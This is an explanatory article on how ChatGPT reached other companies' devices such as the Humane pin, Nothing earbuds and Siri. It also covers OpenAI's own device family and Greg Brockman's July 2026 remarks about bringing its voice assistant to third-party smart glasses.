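# OpenAI's plan to bring ChatGPT to glasses and other manufacturers' devices

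## Before 2025: how ChatGPT first reached other companies' devices

According to IT之家's *OpenAI将打造“贾维斯”式语音助手，未来有望登陆第三方智能眼镜* (2026), a Chinese summary of CNET's reporting, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists on 23 July 2026 that the company wants its voice assistant on every kind of device, eventually including other makers' smart glasses. The programming interfaces for this were still at a very early stage, according to the same summary. Soon afterwards, Brockman told the journalist Joanna Stern that OpenAI is also working on its own "family of devices", Android Authority reported.

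Between late 2023 and the end of 2024, ChatGPT or its underlying technology appeared in a wearable pin, a few brands of glasses, a pair of earbuds and the iPhone. Most of these products disappointed some people, for reasons that are directly relevant to OpenAI's current plan.

### Chatbots, models and APIs

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that people converse with by typing or speaking. It runs on a model, which is a very large set of numbers, adjusted during training on text, images and sound, that a computer uses to work out a reply to each input. OpenAI's models have names such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o. ChatGPT is the product OpenAI builds around them, with an app, user accounts, a record of past conversations and paid subscriptions, so a device maker can use one of these models without using ChatGPT.

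Device makers usually get the model through an API (application programming interface), a documented way for one company's software to send requests to another's. The maker opens a developer account with OpenAI and receives a secret key. Its software sends this key with each question, which may include a photograph or recording. OpenAI's servers return an answer, and OpenAI bills the maker for the processing. The wearer does not need to deal with OpenAI.

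The work happens in a data centre because the strongest models are far too big for a small device. A model of 100 billion numbers, at one byte each, takes up 100 gigabytes of memory, several times what a good phone has. The chips that run such a model at conversational speed also need much more power than a battery in a glasses frame can supply. Even phones can do only part of the work. When Apple (2024) announced Apple Intelligence, its package of AI features, in June of that year, it ran many of the models on the device but sent more complex requests to larger models on its own servers. The only iPhones that supported it at the time were the 15 Pro and 15 Pro Max. The constraint is tighter for glasses. On his blog, the programmer Willison (2026) quoted the view that no chip small enough for the stem of a pair of glasses is both powerful and efficient enough to process a continuous camera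 feed in real time. That remark was about augmented reality, which lays information over everything the wearer sees and is harder than answering a spoken question, but the same shortage of space and battery applies to both.

When someone asks a typical pair of smart glasses a question, the microphones pick up the speech, the glasses send it over Bluetooth to a phone, and the phone sends it over the internet to a data centre. The answer comes back along the same route. Each step adds some delay, the assistant stops working if the connection is lost, and someone has to keep paying for the servers.

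### Three depths of integration

Makers and journalists use "ChatGPT on a device" for several quite different arrangements, and it helps to keep three of them apart.

With **model access**, a device sends requests to an OpenAI model under the device maker's account. The assistant can't use the user's ChatGPT history, and a ChatGPT subscription gives the user no benefits on the device. The Humane AI Pin, a small computer that clipped to the wearer's clothes, worked this way.

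With **account access**, the device signs in to the user's own ChatGPT account and uses that account's memory, settings, connected services and subscription. Apple's assistant, Siri, has offered a form of this since December 2024. Users who link a ChatGPT account to Siri get that account's settings and paid features.

**System access** lets the user wake the assistant at any time, and lets the assistant use the device's microphone, camera and other apps, as a built-in assistant such as Siri can. Apple said in June 2024 that a user would be able to tell Siri to send a friend the photos from Saturday's barbecue, and Siri would find and send them. Only the platform owner, meaning the company that controls the device's operating system, can grant system access. Account access doesn't include it, so an assistant may have years of a person's conversations on file and still be unable to turn on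 the camera.

### The Humane AI Pin

The start-up Humane presented its Ai Pin in November 2023 at a price of $699. The wearer gave it spoken commands, and instead of a screen it had a miniature laser projector that could show information such as the time on the palm of a hand. Humane pitched it as a substitute for the smartphone, according to SiliconANGLE's *HP to acquire assets from ‘Ai Pin’ maker Humane in $116M deal* (2025). The pin used OpenAI's GPT-4 to answer and worked only with a $24 monthly subscription, according to ITdaily's *HP acquires ‘AI Pin’ technology from Humane for $116 million*.

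Reviewers criticized the pin harshly when it reached buyers in 2024. Marques Brownlee, a YouTube gadget reviewer with a very large audience, called his video "The Worst Product I've Ever Reviewed... For Now". Reviewers repeatedly complained that the pin was slow and overheated, according to *OpenAI wants its speaker to feel alive* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). SiliconANGLE also objected that it did nothing most smartphones could not do.

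In February 2025, HP agreed to buy parts of Humane for $116 million and retire the pin, according to Nolan (2025) in *HP is acquiring parts of AI Pin startup Humane for $116 million*. A Fortune newsletter by Lazzaro (2025) put the price at $166 million, which is almost certainly an error, since every other account has the lower figure. Investors had once valued Humane at $850 million, according to Gizmodo's *Humane Bricks Its AI Pin as It Gets Acquired by HP*.

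Heat was a hardware fault in Humane's pin, and a better-made pin with the same access to OpenAI's models might have fared better. Other problems came from getting the models through an API. An API doesn't supply a person's messages, calendar or music, so a maker that wants to replace the phone has to build each of those connections itself. Humane also charged a monthly fee, and a buyer's existing ChatGPT subscription brought no benefit on the pin. Humane switched off its servers on 28 February 2025 and said it would permanently delete customers' data, according to HotHardware's report *Humane's AI Pin Dreams Are Dead As It Sells Assets To HP*. OpenAI's models kept running, but the pins could no longer reach them because they connected through Humane's servers.

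### The first glasses with OpenAI models

Small makers of smart glasses took the same approach at lower risk, because their glasses relied on the user's phone instead of replacing it. In February 2024, Brilliant Labs announced Frame, a pair with a camera and a small display. Its phone app used OpenAI's models, among others. Solos followed in June 2024 with the AirGo Vision, which combined a camera in the frame with GPT-4o. The wearer could look at an object, ask about it, and hear an answer through the glasses' speakers. Unlike Frame, the AirGo Vision had no display. In December 2024, BGR's *Mysterious ChatGPT Hardware Must Be Smart Glasses, Given What OpenAI Just Unveiled* mentioned another company's glasses, then on preorder, that put ChatGPT "front and center". Brilliant Labs announced Frame's successor, Halo, in 2025.

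The weakness of these products for the wearer was their indirect connection to the model. The maker's app controlled what went to the model and what happened to the reply. InternetUA's *OpenAI хоче інтегрувати ChatGPT в розумні окуляри сторонніх розробників* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the July 2026 briefing, described existing glasses' links to OpenAI's models as roundabout and poorer in quality than a direct link would be.

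Selling answers through an API left OpenAI in a weak commercial position, because a device maker can switch to another supplier the next month or use several at once. In March 2026, the Chinese manufacturer Rokid put ChatGPT into its glasses alongside Google's Gemini, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen (Rokid, 2026).

### Nothing's shortcut

On 18 April 2024, Nothing, a London company that makes phones and earbuds, introduced quicker ways to open the ChatGPT app, which still handled the conversation. Owners of its new earbuds, the Ear at $149 and the Ear (a) at $99, could pinch the stem to start speaking to ChatGPT if they had a Nothing phone with the latest software and the app installed, according to Nothing's launch announcement. The phone's software also gained ChatGPT widgets for the home screen and a way to share screenshots with the chatbot. Android Authority's *Nothing bets big on AI with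 ChatGPT integration in Nothing OS* (2024) described the integration as a set of shortcuts that start ChatGPT and paste text or screenshots into it.

This was the simplest way to give users access to their ChatGPT accounts. Users who had signed in to the app on their phone had their own history and subscription available, and Nothing did not have to run its own assistant. The arrangement was inexpensive to build and useful in a limited way because, as BGR noted, users had previously had to open the app before they could start talking.

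The earbud served only as a remote control for an app. ChatGPT received a screenshot when the user chose to share one, and the shortcut did not let it act in other apps. The feature also worked only with Nothing's own phones, where the company could add the shortcuts because it controls the software. After trying the earbuds with a Nothing Phone (2a), SoundGuys called the experience "a mixed bag of potential and limitations". In September 2025, Nothing replaced the Ear with the Ear (3).

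### ChatGPT inside Siri

Apple's adoption of ChatGPT was by far the largest of the early cases, and the one in which a platform owner set the terms. Apple announced on 10 June 2024 that it would integrate ChatGPT, using GPT-4o, and released the integration on 11 December in updates for the iPhone, iPad and Mac (Apple, 2024). Users could ask Siri a question and get ChatGPT's answer without opening another app. ChatGPT could also draft and illustrate text in Writing Tools, Apple's editing feature. On the iPhone 16, users could point the camera at a complicated diagram and ask ChatGPT to explain it.

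The ChatGPT extension is off until the user enables it, according to Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*, terms dated December 2025. Once it is on, if the user names ChatGPT, as in "ask ChatGPT to write a poem", Siri sends the request to ChatGPT without asking permission. Otherwise, Apple's software determines whether ChatGPT might have a useful answer, and if so, Siri asks permission first. Users can turn off this confirmation for questions, but according to OpenAI's *Apple Intelligence* help page, Siri always asks before sending a file.

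Signing in is optional, and it changes what OpenAI may do with the request.

| | Without a ChatGPT account | With a ChatGPT account |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | OpenAI must not keep requests or answers, unless the law requires it | OpenAI may log requests, attachments and session history |
| Training | OpenAI must not train models on them | OpenAI may do so, depending on the account's settings |
| Paid features | None | Those of the user's subscription |

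In both cases Apple hides the user's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, but passes on an approximate location, along with the time zone, country, language and type of device. The security researcher Magid (2025) found in *AppleStorm* that requests travel through Apple's servers rather than directly to OpenAI. He also reported that copies of some requests go to Apple's own search service for Siri. If a user moves a conversation from Siri into the ChatGPT app, these protections no longer apply and OpenAI's ordinary privacy policy does, according to OpenAI's *How your data is handled when you use ChatGPT through Apple’s integrations*.

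This design is careful about privacy and gives the strictest terms to the people who share the least data. It also gave ChatGPT nothing close to system access. Siri controlled the microphone and when ChatGPT was offered, and ChatGPT answered the requests Siri passed to it. Apple reserved deeper abilities for Siri, such as acting on what is on the screen or working across apps, although in December 2024 it still listed those as coming in later months.

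OpenAI came to regard the deal as a bad one. MacRumors' *OpenAI Considering Legal Action Against Apple Over 'Strained' Siri Partnership* (2026) relays a May 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI was weighing legal action against Apple. An unnamed OpenAI executive called the deal a "failure". OpenAI had hoped for billions of dollars a year in subscriptions, on which Apple takes a cut when users sign up through the iPhone's settings, but the revenue fell far short. It had also expected a more prominent place in Siri and a presence in more of Apple's apps. Because of Apple's secrecy, OpenAI had not known beforehand exactly how ChatGPT would appear on the devices.

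These grievances come from one side, and at least one is overstated. MacRumors wrote that users have to say or type "ChatGPT" to get its answers. Under Apple's terms, they don't have to, and Nusca (2026), in *OpenAI may take legal action against Apple over Siri’s ChatGPT integration*, reported that Siri passed a question to ChatGPT when asked whether OpenAI had ever sued Apple. The complaint that answers inside Siri contain less than those in the ChatGPT app is harder to dismiss, because it gives people a reason to use the app instead and leaves the integration with little to offer.

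Nusca's test shows that the feature still worked in May 2026, but its special position was less secure. MacRumors' *Apple Plans to Let Rival AI Chatbots Integrate With Siri* (2026) relayed a March Bloomberg report that Apple would open Siri to other companies' chatbots in iOS 27, the next version of the iPhone's software. Apple did not announce the change at its developer conference in June, according to Tom's Guide's *WWDC 2026 was Apple's AI renaissance*. In July Apple sued OpenAI over trade secrets. By then OpenAI had bought io, the hardware company of former Apple designer Jony Ive, and was developing devices that would not require another company's permission.

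## May 2025 to July 2026: OpenAI starts a device family of its own

OpenAI announced on 21 May 2025 that it was buying io Products, the start-up that Jony Ive had founded a year earlier with Scott Cannon, Evans Hankey and Tang Tan. Fortune (2025) reported a price of $6.5 billion that day, but the announcement, a short letter on OpenAI's website, did not include one. In the letter, Ive and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that they had been working together quietly for two years.

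Ive leads the device project from outside OpenAI. He kept his own design firm, LoveFrom, which has 50 to 60 people in San Francisco. When the merger closed in July 2025, io's engineers joined OpenAI, while LoveFrom stayed independent and took on what Altman and Ive (2025), in *A letter from Sam & Jony*, called "deep design and creative responsibilities" across the company. In practice, OpenAI's staff do the engineering and LoveFrom decides what the devices look like.

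The plan covered several products from the start. In the original announcement letter, quoted by Dezeen, the two men wrote of their ambition to make "a new family of products". Altman used a similar phrase under oath a month later, though OpenAI has since cut the original from the letter. Greg Brockman was therefore repeating an old description when he spoke of a "family of devices" in July 2026.

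### The leaked staff call

Altman also briefed OpenAI's employees on the day of the announcement, and a recording of the call reached the Wall Street Journal. According to BGR's *Here are the first details about io's upcoming screenless ChatGPT device* (2025), he described a third "core device" that people would put on their desks after a MacBook Pro and an iPhone. It would fit in a pocket and be fully aware of its owner's surroundings and life, but it would not be a phone or a pair of glasses. Altman talked of selling 100 million, possibly faster than any company had sold that many of a new kind of product. Quartz, summarizing the same article, gave the end of 2026 as the target for shipping the first version.

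Altman also told the staff why OpenAI had bought io outright. Under the original plan, the companies would have stayed separate, with OpenAI writing the software and io making the hardware. Altman dropped that plan once he came to see the device as central to how people would use OpenAI's products. He and Ive had become excited about the idea of OpenAI mailing new computers to ChatGPT subscribers. OpenAI would own the platform on those computers and could give ChatGPT the system access that Apple had kept for Siri.

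These are Altman's own words, although he did not mean them for the public. He was rallying his employees on the day of a very large purchase, so the 100 million is best read as an ambition.

### What OpenAI told a court

A lawsuit soon forced OpenAI to be more exact. On 9 June 2025 iyO, a start-up developing an earbud-like "audio computer", sued OpenAI, io, Altman and Ive because io's name was similar to its own. Eleven days later a judge temporarily barred them from using the io name for similar products, and OpenAI took down its web page about the venture.

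In his sworn declaration, Altman said that he and Ive had chosen the name in the summer of 2023 for "a family of devices that would allow people to use AI in new ways". Tan, who later became OpenAI's chief hardware officer, said the prototype Altman had praised in the announcement video was at least a year from going on sale. Its design was not final, he said, "but it is not an in-ear device, nor a wearable device".

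OpenAI had a reason to stress the differences, because a court is more likely to find that a name infringes a trademark when the two companies' products are alike. But a false statement under oath would have been a serious risk, and Tan's statement is the firmest evidence from 2025 about the first device. It covers only that prototype, not the rest of the family. It also seems to conflict with BGR's account of the staff call, in which the company had settled on the product in the autumn of 2024. Both can be true if OpenAI had chosen what to build but was still working out the details.

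9to5Mac's *OpenAI vs. iyO* drew a bolder conclusion from the same papers, that io "obviously" planned an in-ear device. Its main evidence was that an io engineer had ordered iyO's headphones in March 2025. They were among at least 30 different headphones that io bought around that time. The engineer said io wanted to understand the current state of audio products, which a team designing a speaker would also want to know.

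### Altman on smart glasses

In July 2025 reporters outside the Sun Valley conference, a yearly gathering of media and technology executives, asked Altman whether the thick-armed sunglasses he was wearing were smart glasses. "No, absolutely not, I don't like smart glasses," he replied, in a video clip that UploadVR's *OpenAI Reportedly Considering Making ChatGPT Glasses* reproduced. This was an offhand remark about his own taste, and he did not say what OpenAI would or would not build.

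Two months later the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had considered making glasses after all. Its unnamed sources also mentioned a digital voice recorder and a wearable pin, but the product OpenAI had discussed with suppliers resembled a smart speaker without a display, according to heise online's *Glasses, smart speakers, and more*. The first devices were due in late 2026 or early 2027. UploadVR understood the speaker to be an addition to the pocket-sized device discussed on the staff call.

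The most solid parts of that report concerned manufacturing. Luxshare, a Chinese company that assembles iPhones and AirPods, had won a contract to assemble at least one OpenAI device, and OpenAI had approached a second Apple supplier, Goertek, about components such as speaker modules. Using LinkedIn profiles, The Information also counted more than two dozen people who had moved from Apple's consumer hardware teams to OpenAI that year, up from about ten in 2024. The contract and the hiring are good evidence that OpenAI meant to ship a device, but not that the device would be glasses. The word "considered" is also weak evidence, since hardware companies consider many products that they never sell.

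Altman and Ive gave few details in public. They appeared on stage together in November 2025, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's first device is iPhone-level revolutionary* that the first prototypes were ready and the device would come out in less than two years. Altman said it would have an "incredible contextual awareness of your whole life" and hinted at more devices to follow. He did not describe its shape or say whether it had a screen.

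### The first device moves to 2027

"Less than two years" was already a looser target than the end of 2026. The announcement video had pointed to 2026, and the Ninth Circuit still relied on it in December 2025 when it upheld the order against the io name in *IYO, Inc. v. IO Products, Inc* (2025). In January 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said at an Axios event in Davos that the company was "on track" to unveil its first device in the second half of the year. He called that timing "most likely" but would not promise that the device would go on sale in 2026. He also declined to say whether it was a pin, an earpiece or something else, according to Axios' *OpenAI aims to debut first device in 2026*.

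At the same event, Qualcomm's chief executive, Cristiano Amon, said that about 10 million pairs of AI glasses were already shipping each year. He expected glasses to become the largest category of AI device by volume, with shipments reaching 100 million a year by 2026 or 2027. Qualcomm sells chips for such glasses, so it has an interest in high forecasts. Even so, his estimate of current sales helps to explain why OpenAI, which had started with a different device, might reconsider glasses. Altman's figure of 100 million would equal ten years of sales for the whole category at the January 2026 rate.

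On 9 February 2026 OpenAI asked the court to postpone a hearing in the lawsuit and said it had decided not to use the io name, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Asks Injunction Hearing Delay, Says It Dropped 'Io' Name* (2026). Peter Welinder, an OpenAI vice president, explained the decision. MacRumors' *OpenAI's Jony Ive-Designed Device Delayed to 2027* (2026) noted that the company also told the court its first hardware device would not ship to customers before the end of February 2027, and that it had not yet made any packaging or marketing materials. This was the firmest date given for the device.

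The filing was consistent with Lehane's statement, although several outlets reported a contradiction. He had spoken of showing the device, and the filing was about delivering it. The filing put delivery at least two months after the target from the staff call, and its "not before" wording set no latest date.

Despite the promise about the name, Judge Trina Thompson found a reasonable possibility that OpenAI would use "IO" again. Her *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 23 April 2026) also records OpenAI's position that its first hardware product "will not be an in-ear device".

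That makes one rumour from January look doubtful. A leaker known as Smart Pikachu had claimed that Ive's team was prioritising a behind-the-ear wearable that could launch as early as September 2026. MacRumors reported the claim in *OpenAI on Track to Unveil First AI Device This Year* (2026), but cautioned that it might concern a later product. The lawyers' wording does not quite exclude such a device, because one worn behind the ear need not be "in-ear". But Tan had also ruled out a wearable, and a September launch does not fit the filing.

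### A speaker first, with glasses in 2028 at the earliest

On 20 February 2026, The Information published a more detailed account, again from unnamed people, which Kachwala (2026) summarized for Reuters in *OpenAI developing AI devices including smart speaker, The Information reports*. According to the account, more than 200 people at OpenAI were working on devices. The first would be a smart speaker priced at $200 to $300, with a camera to take in information about its users and their surroundings. Smart glasses and a smart lamp were possible later products, and the glasses would probably not be ready for mass production until 2028. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

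heise online gave more of the original report. In a presentation in the summer of 2025, executives had explained that the speaker could watch its users on video and prompt them to do things that would help them reach their goals. It would also let people pay by recognizing their faces. The date for the glasses came from a person involved in their development, a better-placed source than the word "possibly" might suggest, and one whose existence implies that some work on glasses had begun. OpenAI had prototypes of the lamp, but it was unclear whether it would ever sell one. The whole range was at an early stage and both designs and dates could still change.

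The sources also described friction over the division of labour, with people at OpenAI finding LoveFrom slow to revise its designs and reluctant to show how it arrived at them. If that is right, the arrangement that brought in Ive is a reason to treat the later dates with caution.

Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported on 26 June that Paul Meade, the Apple vice president in charge of the Vision Pro headset and the company's planned smart glasses, was leaving for OpenAI's hardware unit. The Information and TechCrunch reported the same the next day, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hires Apple's Vision Pro chief Paul Meade*. Meade had been at Apple since 2010 and had worked on the iPhone and iPad before the headset, as MacRumors' *Apple Loses Another Top Executive to OpenAI* (2026) reported.

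Meade's appointment makes OpenAI better able to build glasses but does not show that it has decided to. Bloomberg's sources said only that he would work on the "upcoming family of AI-powered devices", in a passage that 9to5Mac quoted. His field is fitting cameras, sensors and batteries into a small case, and a portable speaker with a camera also needs that expertise.

### Bloomberg's five products

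On 14 July 2026 Bloomberg published the fullest description so far of the first device, citing people familiar with the project. It is a screenless speaker that OpenAI thinks of as a new type of home computer. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that it plays media, controls appliances, answers questions and responds to messages, and that it becomes more personalized over time by drawing on information such as the owner's emails. Mechanical parts move on their own to make the speaker seem alive. A rechargeable battery lets the owner carry it from the laundry room to the kitchen (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker*).

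OpenAI was developing five hardware products, including the speaker and a smartphone replacement, according to BGR's *OpenAI's First Device Might Have Been Revealed*. The speaker would run on GPT-Live, a family of voice models released that month that can listen and speak at the same time. eWeek's *Rumor* reported that The Information had earlier linked OpenAI's work on such a model to its plans for devices that people mainly talk to.

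A battery-powered speaker that moves around the house somewhat resembles the pocket-sized "core device" of May 2025, and the two may be the same product at different stages. OpenAI had not said they were, nor had it publicly confirmed that it was making a speaker.

The first hardware OpenAI shipped was much more modest, a small keypad called the Codex Micro for programmers who use OpenAI's coding tool Codex. OpenAI made it with the keyboard maker Work Louder, and it reached customers on 15 July.

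A week later, Forlini and Herrera (2026) reported in *Sam Altman and Jony Ive formed a dream team to reinvent hardware* that the hardware group had more than 400 people, about twice The Information's February figure. A source familiar with the plans told them that the design of the first device was final. They also mentioned a report by the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo that OpenAI might make a smartphone on which AI agents replace apps. Apple's trade-secrets lawsuit, filed earlier that month, could still slow the work.

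The table gives the main products that these reports attributed to OpenAI by 22 July 2026, which are not necessarily Bloomberg's five.

| Product | Reported status | Reported date | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenless speaker with camera | First device, design final | Not before the end of February 2027 | Unnamed sources for the product; OpenAI's court filing for the date of its "first hardware device" |
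| Smartphone or a replacement for it | In development | None | Unnamed sources and an analyst |
| Smart glasses | Possible | Mass production in 2028 at the earliest | Unnamed sources |
| Smart lamp | Prototypes, may never go on sale | None | Unnamed sources |
| Wearable pin | Considered | None | Unnamed sources |
| Voice recorder | Considered | None | Unnamed sources |
| Behind-the-ear wearable | Claimed priority, doubtful | September 2026 | Pseudonymous leaker |

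The change on glasses since 2025 was smaller than the headlines suggest. Altman had ruled them out as the first device and said he personally disliked them, but neither remark committed OpenAI to staying out of the market. Apart from Meade's move, which may or may not be a sign, all the evidence that OpenAI would make glasses came from unnamed people. Forlini and Herrera still listed glasses among the products "rumored" to be in the range.

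Even the people who said that OpenAI was working on glasses did not expect mass production before 2028. OpenAI's own glasses were therefore at least 17 months away when Brockman talked to journalists on 23 July about putting ChatGPT in other makers' glasses. Until its own glasses were ready, the company could offer ChatGPT on glasses only through other manufacturers' products.

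## 23 to 29 July 2026: what OpenAI said about glasses and other makers' devices

On Thursday 23 July 2026, OpenAI brought its new voice technology to the ChatGPT app for desktop and laptop computers, and Brockman met reporters in New York the same day, mainly to discuss the launch. According to Fortune (2026), people could now give their computers tasks aloud, and programmers could talk while they worked in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Brockman also discussed other companies' devices, and the fullest accounts of those remarks are based on reporting by CNET, one of the outlets present.

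It is reasonably certain that the briefing took place on Thursday 23 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI president Greg Brockman*, puts it on the day of the launch, and IT之家's summary of CNET's report also gives the 23rd. Where sources give 24 July, the reason is probably a publication date or the time difference, because an afternoon in New York is already the next day in much of Asia.

The name of the voice feature also varies. OpenAI calls the desktop feature ChatGPT Voice. It runs on GPT-Live, which OpenAI had released on phones earlier in July. The Chinese and Ukrainian summaries call the feature "ChatGPT Live", apparently a blend of the two names.

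### What Brockman told the reporters

IT之家 has the longest version of his answer about other companies' devices. He said OpenAI cares a great deal about integration with other devices and services and regards it as an important use of its API. He said anyone would be able to connect once the API was open, and that OpenAI wanted to go ahead, but the APIs it might use were still at a very early stage. He added that the voice assistant should be one common interface on all devices. *OpenAI More Interested In Devices Now*, from the newsletter The Shift, quotes two fragments of the English, that OpenAI is "very interested" in bringing ChatGPT to wearables and that ChatGPT should become "the interface" across devices.

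In the remarks that IT之家 presents as Brockman's own, he speaks of devices in general and does not use the word "glasses", which appears in the article's headline and introduction. A reporter may well have asked him about glasses, and his answer would cover them in any case. But InternetUA exaggerated when it described glasses as one of the key directions for OpenAI's products.

OpenAI had sold access to its models through an API for years, and makers of glasses had used it since 2024. The early APIs he mentioned must therefore do something the existing one did not, but he did not explain what. They might have extended model access to the new voice model, or let a device sign in to the user's own ChatGPT account. His wish for one assistant on every device fits account access better, since a common interface would need an assistant that remembers the user on both the laptop and the glasses.

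At the briefing, OpenAI described a longer-term goal of building a voice assistant like Jarvis, the computerized butler in the *Iron Man* films, and Brockman said the company was preparing to move in that direction. Such an assistant would need system access to work inside other apps, and OpenAI's own APIs cannot grant that access.

On a computer, OpenAI already had part of the answer in Codex, which can operate the whole machine. Brockman expected Codex to become far more capable. He said the voice feature was tied to the Codex app for the time being, but that it didn't need to be and that keeping the two together made little sense. This may be the most useful thing he said for glasses, because they have no desktop for Codex to operate, and a voice assistant that could act only through the Codex app would be limited to conversation. If OpenAI separated the two, someone wearing glasses could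 in principle ask for a task and have an agent do it elsewhere.

At the same briefing, Brockman suggested that OpenAI's own hardware might not follow the ideas behind the wearables already on sale. He said the company was working on a problem that others had long neglected and had an angle that other products might not cover. He did not identify the problem, so his remarks do not indicate what form the device might take.

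### From the briefing to the headlines

InternetUA reported that AI apps in smart glasses need the device's cameras to understand the wearer's surroundings, and that Brockman had stressed this approach as a matter of principle for OpenAI. The point about cameras probably did not come from him. IT之家, which reproduces much more of what he said, does not mention cameras. Most likely, CNET's reporter was describing what glasses would need, and the point was misattributed to Brockman as other sites repeated the story. InternetUA credited another website, noworries.news, as its source, so its version was at least two steps removed from CNET's.

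Sabah's *OpenAI’dan giyilebilir teknoloji hamlesi* (2026), a Turkish report, made a similar claim about an assistant that is always running. It correctly noted that wearables need a different interface from phones, but then said that special solutions able to run constantly in the background were already in production. No other account of the briefing includes this. A good assistant on glasses does need cameras and the ability to run in the background, but OpenAI had not promised either.

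The headlines varied in the same way. IT之家's said only that the assistant might reach third-party glasses in the future. The Russian report *Создатели ChatGPT готовят ответ Джарвису из «Железного человека»* (Jin, 2026) said that OpenAI wants to add the chatbot to glasses and gadgets from various makers, which is a fair account of Brockman's position. Sabah's headline said ChatGPT was coming to smart glasses, and The Shift told its subscribers that "ChatGPT is headed to wearables". Both presented OpenAI's interest as a settled plan. Sabah also wrote that OpenAI planned to get past privacy, security and legal obstacles through partnerships with hardware makers, but no other report of the briefing mentions such partnerships.

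None of the reports names a partner, a supported pair of glasses, a date, a price or a published interface that developers could try. Apple and the phone maker Nothing were both far more specific when they announced their ChatGPT integrations in 2024.

The missing partner is the least worrying of these gaps. Apple's arrangement was a deal between two companies, whereas Brockman described an API that anyone could use once it opened. An open API can launch without a famous partner, but it needs documentation. Until OpenAI published some, a glasses maker had nothing to build with and could not find out whether its customers would be able to use their own ChatGPT accounts.

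### "Clicking and typing is a phase"

Brockman's interest in other companies' devices follows from a broader belief about how people will use computers. "I think voice will be the interface of the future," he told the reporters, in remarks quoted by Forlini. He said that people have to "contort" themselves around the machine to use a keyboard and mouse, while speech brings the computer closer to them. He called clicking and typing "a phase" and said, "It was never what we wanted to be doing." He argued that nobody did this a hundred years ago and that nobody would want to in a couple of years.

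The historical part of the argument is weak. Offices were full of typewriters in 1926, and typing outlived them because it does some things well. Forlini granted that staring at a small screen all day is dull, but she doubted that voice could fully replace the keyboard. She thought detailed editing, code review, research and even writing instructions for an AI would be very difficult by voice alone. Writing also helps people think a problem through. These objections are hard to answer for office workers, who were the audience for that day's launch.

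Some evidence suggests that people want to talk to their computers. Forlini reported that the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures had fitted four desks with microphones for dictation because some of its investors found that typing slowed them down. They used Wispr Flow, a dictation program used at 450 of the 500 largest American companies, according to figures she took from Upstarts Media. OpenAI says more than 150 million people a week use ChatGPT's voice and dictation features. But dictation produces text that people can read and correct on a screen. Its popularity shows that speaking can be a faster way to write, but it is much weaker evidence that people want to do without the screen, as they would have to with a speaker or simple glasses.

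The second difficulty is dictating around other people. Menlo told Forlini that its investors sometimes "feel a bit awkward" doing so in an open-plan office. Wispr has designed its software to pick up a low voice for people who sit close together, but Forlini thought whispering to a computer might be even stranger than talking to it.

Brockman had a commercial reason to be confident. He was launching a voice product that day, and Forlini wrote that OpenAI presents voice as one of its advantages over Anthropic and Google. Even so, his case is stronger for glasses than for laptops, because glasses have no keyboard and the alternatives to speech are tapping the frame or taking out a phone. Someone who types all day at work might gladly talk to an assistant while cooking or carrying shopping. Voice could therefore become the main way to use glasses and speakers even if office workers kept their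 keyboards. That would fall well short of Brockman's prediction, but it would be enough to justify putting ChatGPT on other makers' devices.

### The interview with Joanna Stern

Less than a week later, Brockman discussed hardware again, this time in an interview on Joanna Stern's YouTube channel. The interview was online by the night of 29 July, California time. The first articles about it appeared within an hour of each other that night, and some are dated 30 July because it was past midnight on the east coast.

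"We are building a family of devices," OpenAI's president said, according to T3's *OpenAI's first device could basically be a ChatGPT-powered Echo Show*. He would not confirm the smart speaker that Bloomberg had described two weeks before, or the older rumours of a wearable like Humane's pin, Bonifield reported in *OpenAI president says it’s ‘building a family of devices’*. His only description of the devices was that they should be very useful and that people should want them in their lives, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Not just one*.

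Asked whether the device needs a screen, Brockman replied, "we'll just have to see". T3 took this as a hint that one of the products might have one, and its headline compared it to Amazon's Echo Show, a smart speaker with a display. Brockman's refusal to answer is weak evidence for that, and the reports from people familiar with the project described a speaker without a screen. Altman had also leaned towards a device without a screen in an interview with Alex Kantrowitz of the newsletter Big Technology on 18 December 2025, according to The Star's *Sam Altman hints at the radical design choices behind OpenAI’s upcoming devices* (2025).

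Altman had also spoken of a family of devices in that interview, so The Next Web's *OpenAI is building ‘a family of devices,’ Greg Brockman confirms* (2026) overstated the news when it presented Brockman's words as putting the company's hardware ambitions on the record. The new information was that Brockman, OpenAI's president, still described the project this way after Apple had sued over it. He told Stern, about the lawsuit, that OpenAI had "no interest in other companies' trade secrets".

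The only new statement about timing was Brockman's "you can expect them soon", as Bonifield quotes it, or "you should expect them soon" in T3's version. If he meant that OpenAI would show a device in 2026 and sell it in 2027, this fits both OpenAI's February court filing and Chris Lehane's January forecast, reported by Axios, of news "much later in the year". Agarwal (2026) noted in *OpenAI president confirms a family of ChatGPT devices is coming soon* that Brockman had kept quiet about release dates and specifications.

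T3 also reported Brockman's reason for making several devices, which is that OpenAI gets value from the chips it is developing by offering ChatGPT on a range of devices. OpenAI had announced only one chip, Jalapeño, which it designed for data centres with the chip company Broadcom. If T3 understood him correctly, the same reasoning supports offering ChatGPT on other companies' glasses, because questions asked through them would also go to a data centre and could be processed on the same chips.

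Brockman repeated his case for voice in a slightly milder form. He called speech "a far more natural way to interact with a machine", The Next Web reported, and now expected people to talk to computers for the "vast majority" of what they do. He acknowledged the problem of open offices by mentioning the soundproof "beak" masks some people have begun to wear over their mouths. He doesn't use one and, according to Bonifield, accepted that nobody thinks they are a good solution. He still took them as a sign of real demand, though they are equally good evidence of how much people dislike being overheard.

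Stern's interview also touched on doubts about how private ChatGPT's "temporary chat" is, a mode for conversations that people do not want to keep. Brockman said that OpenAI was developing technology to give "verifiable, auditable guarantees" that only the AI can review a user's private data. Such a guarantee would cover only OpenAI's handling of the data. On another company's glasses, the sound and pictures would first pass through that company's software.

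### What the two statements commit OpenAI to

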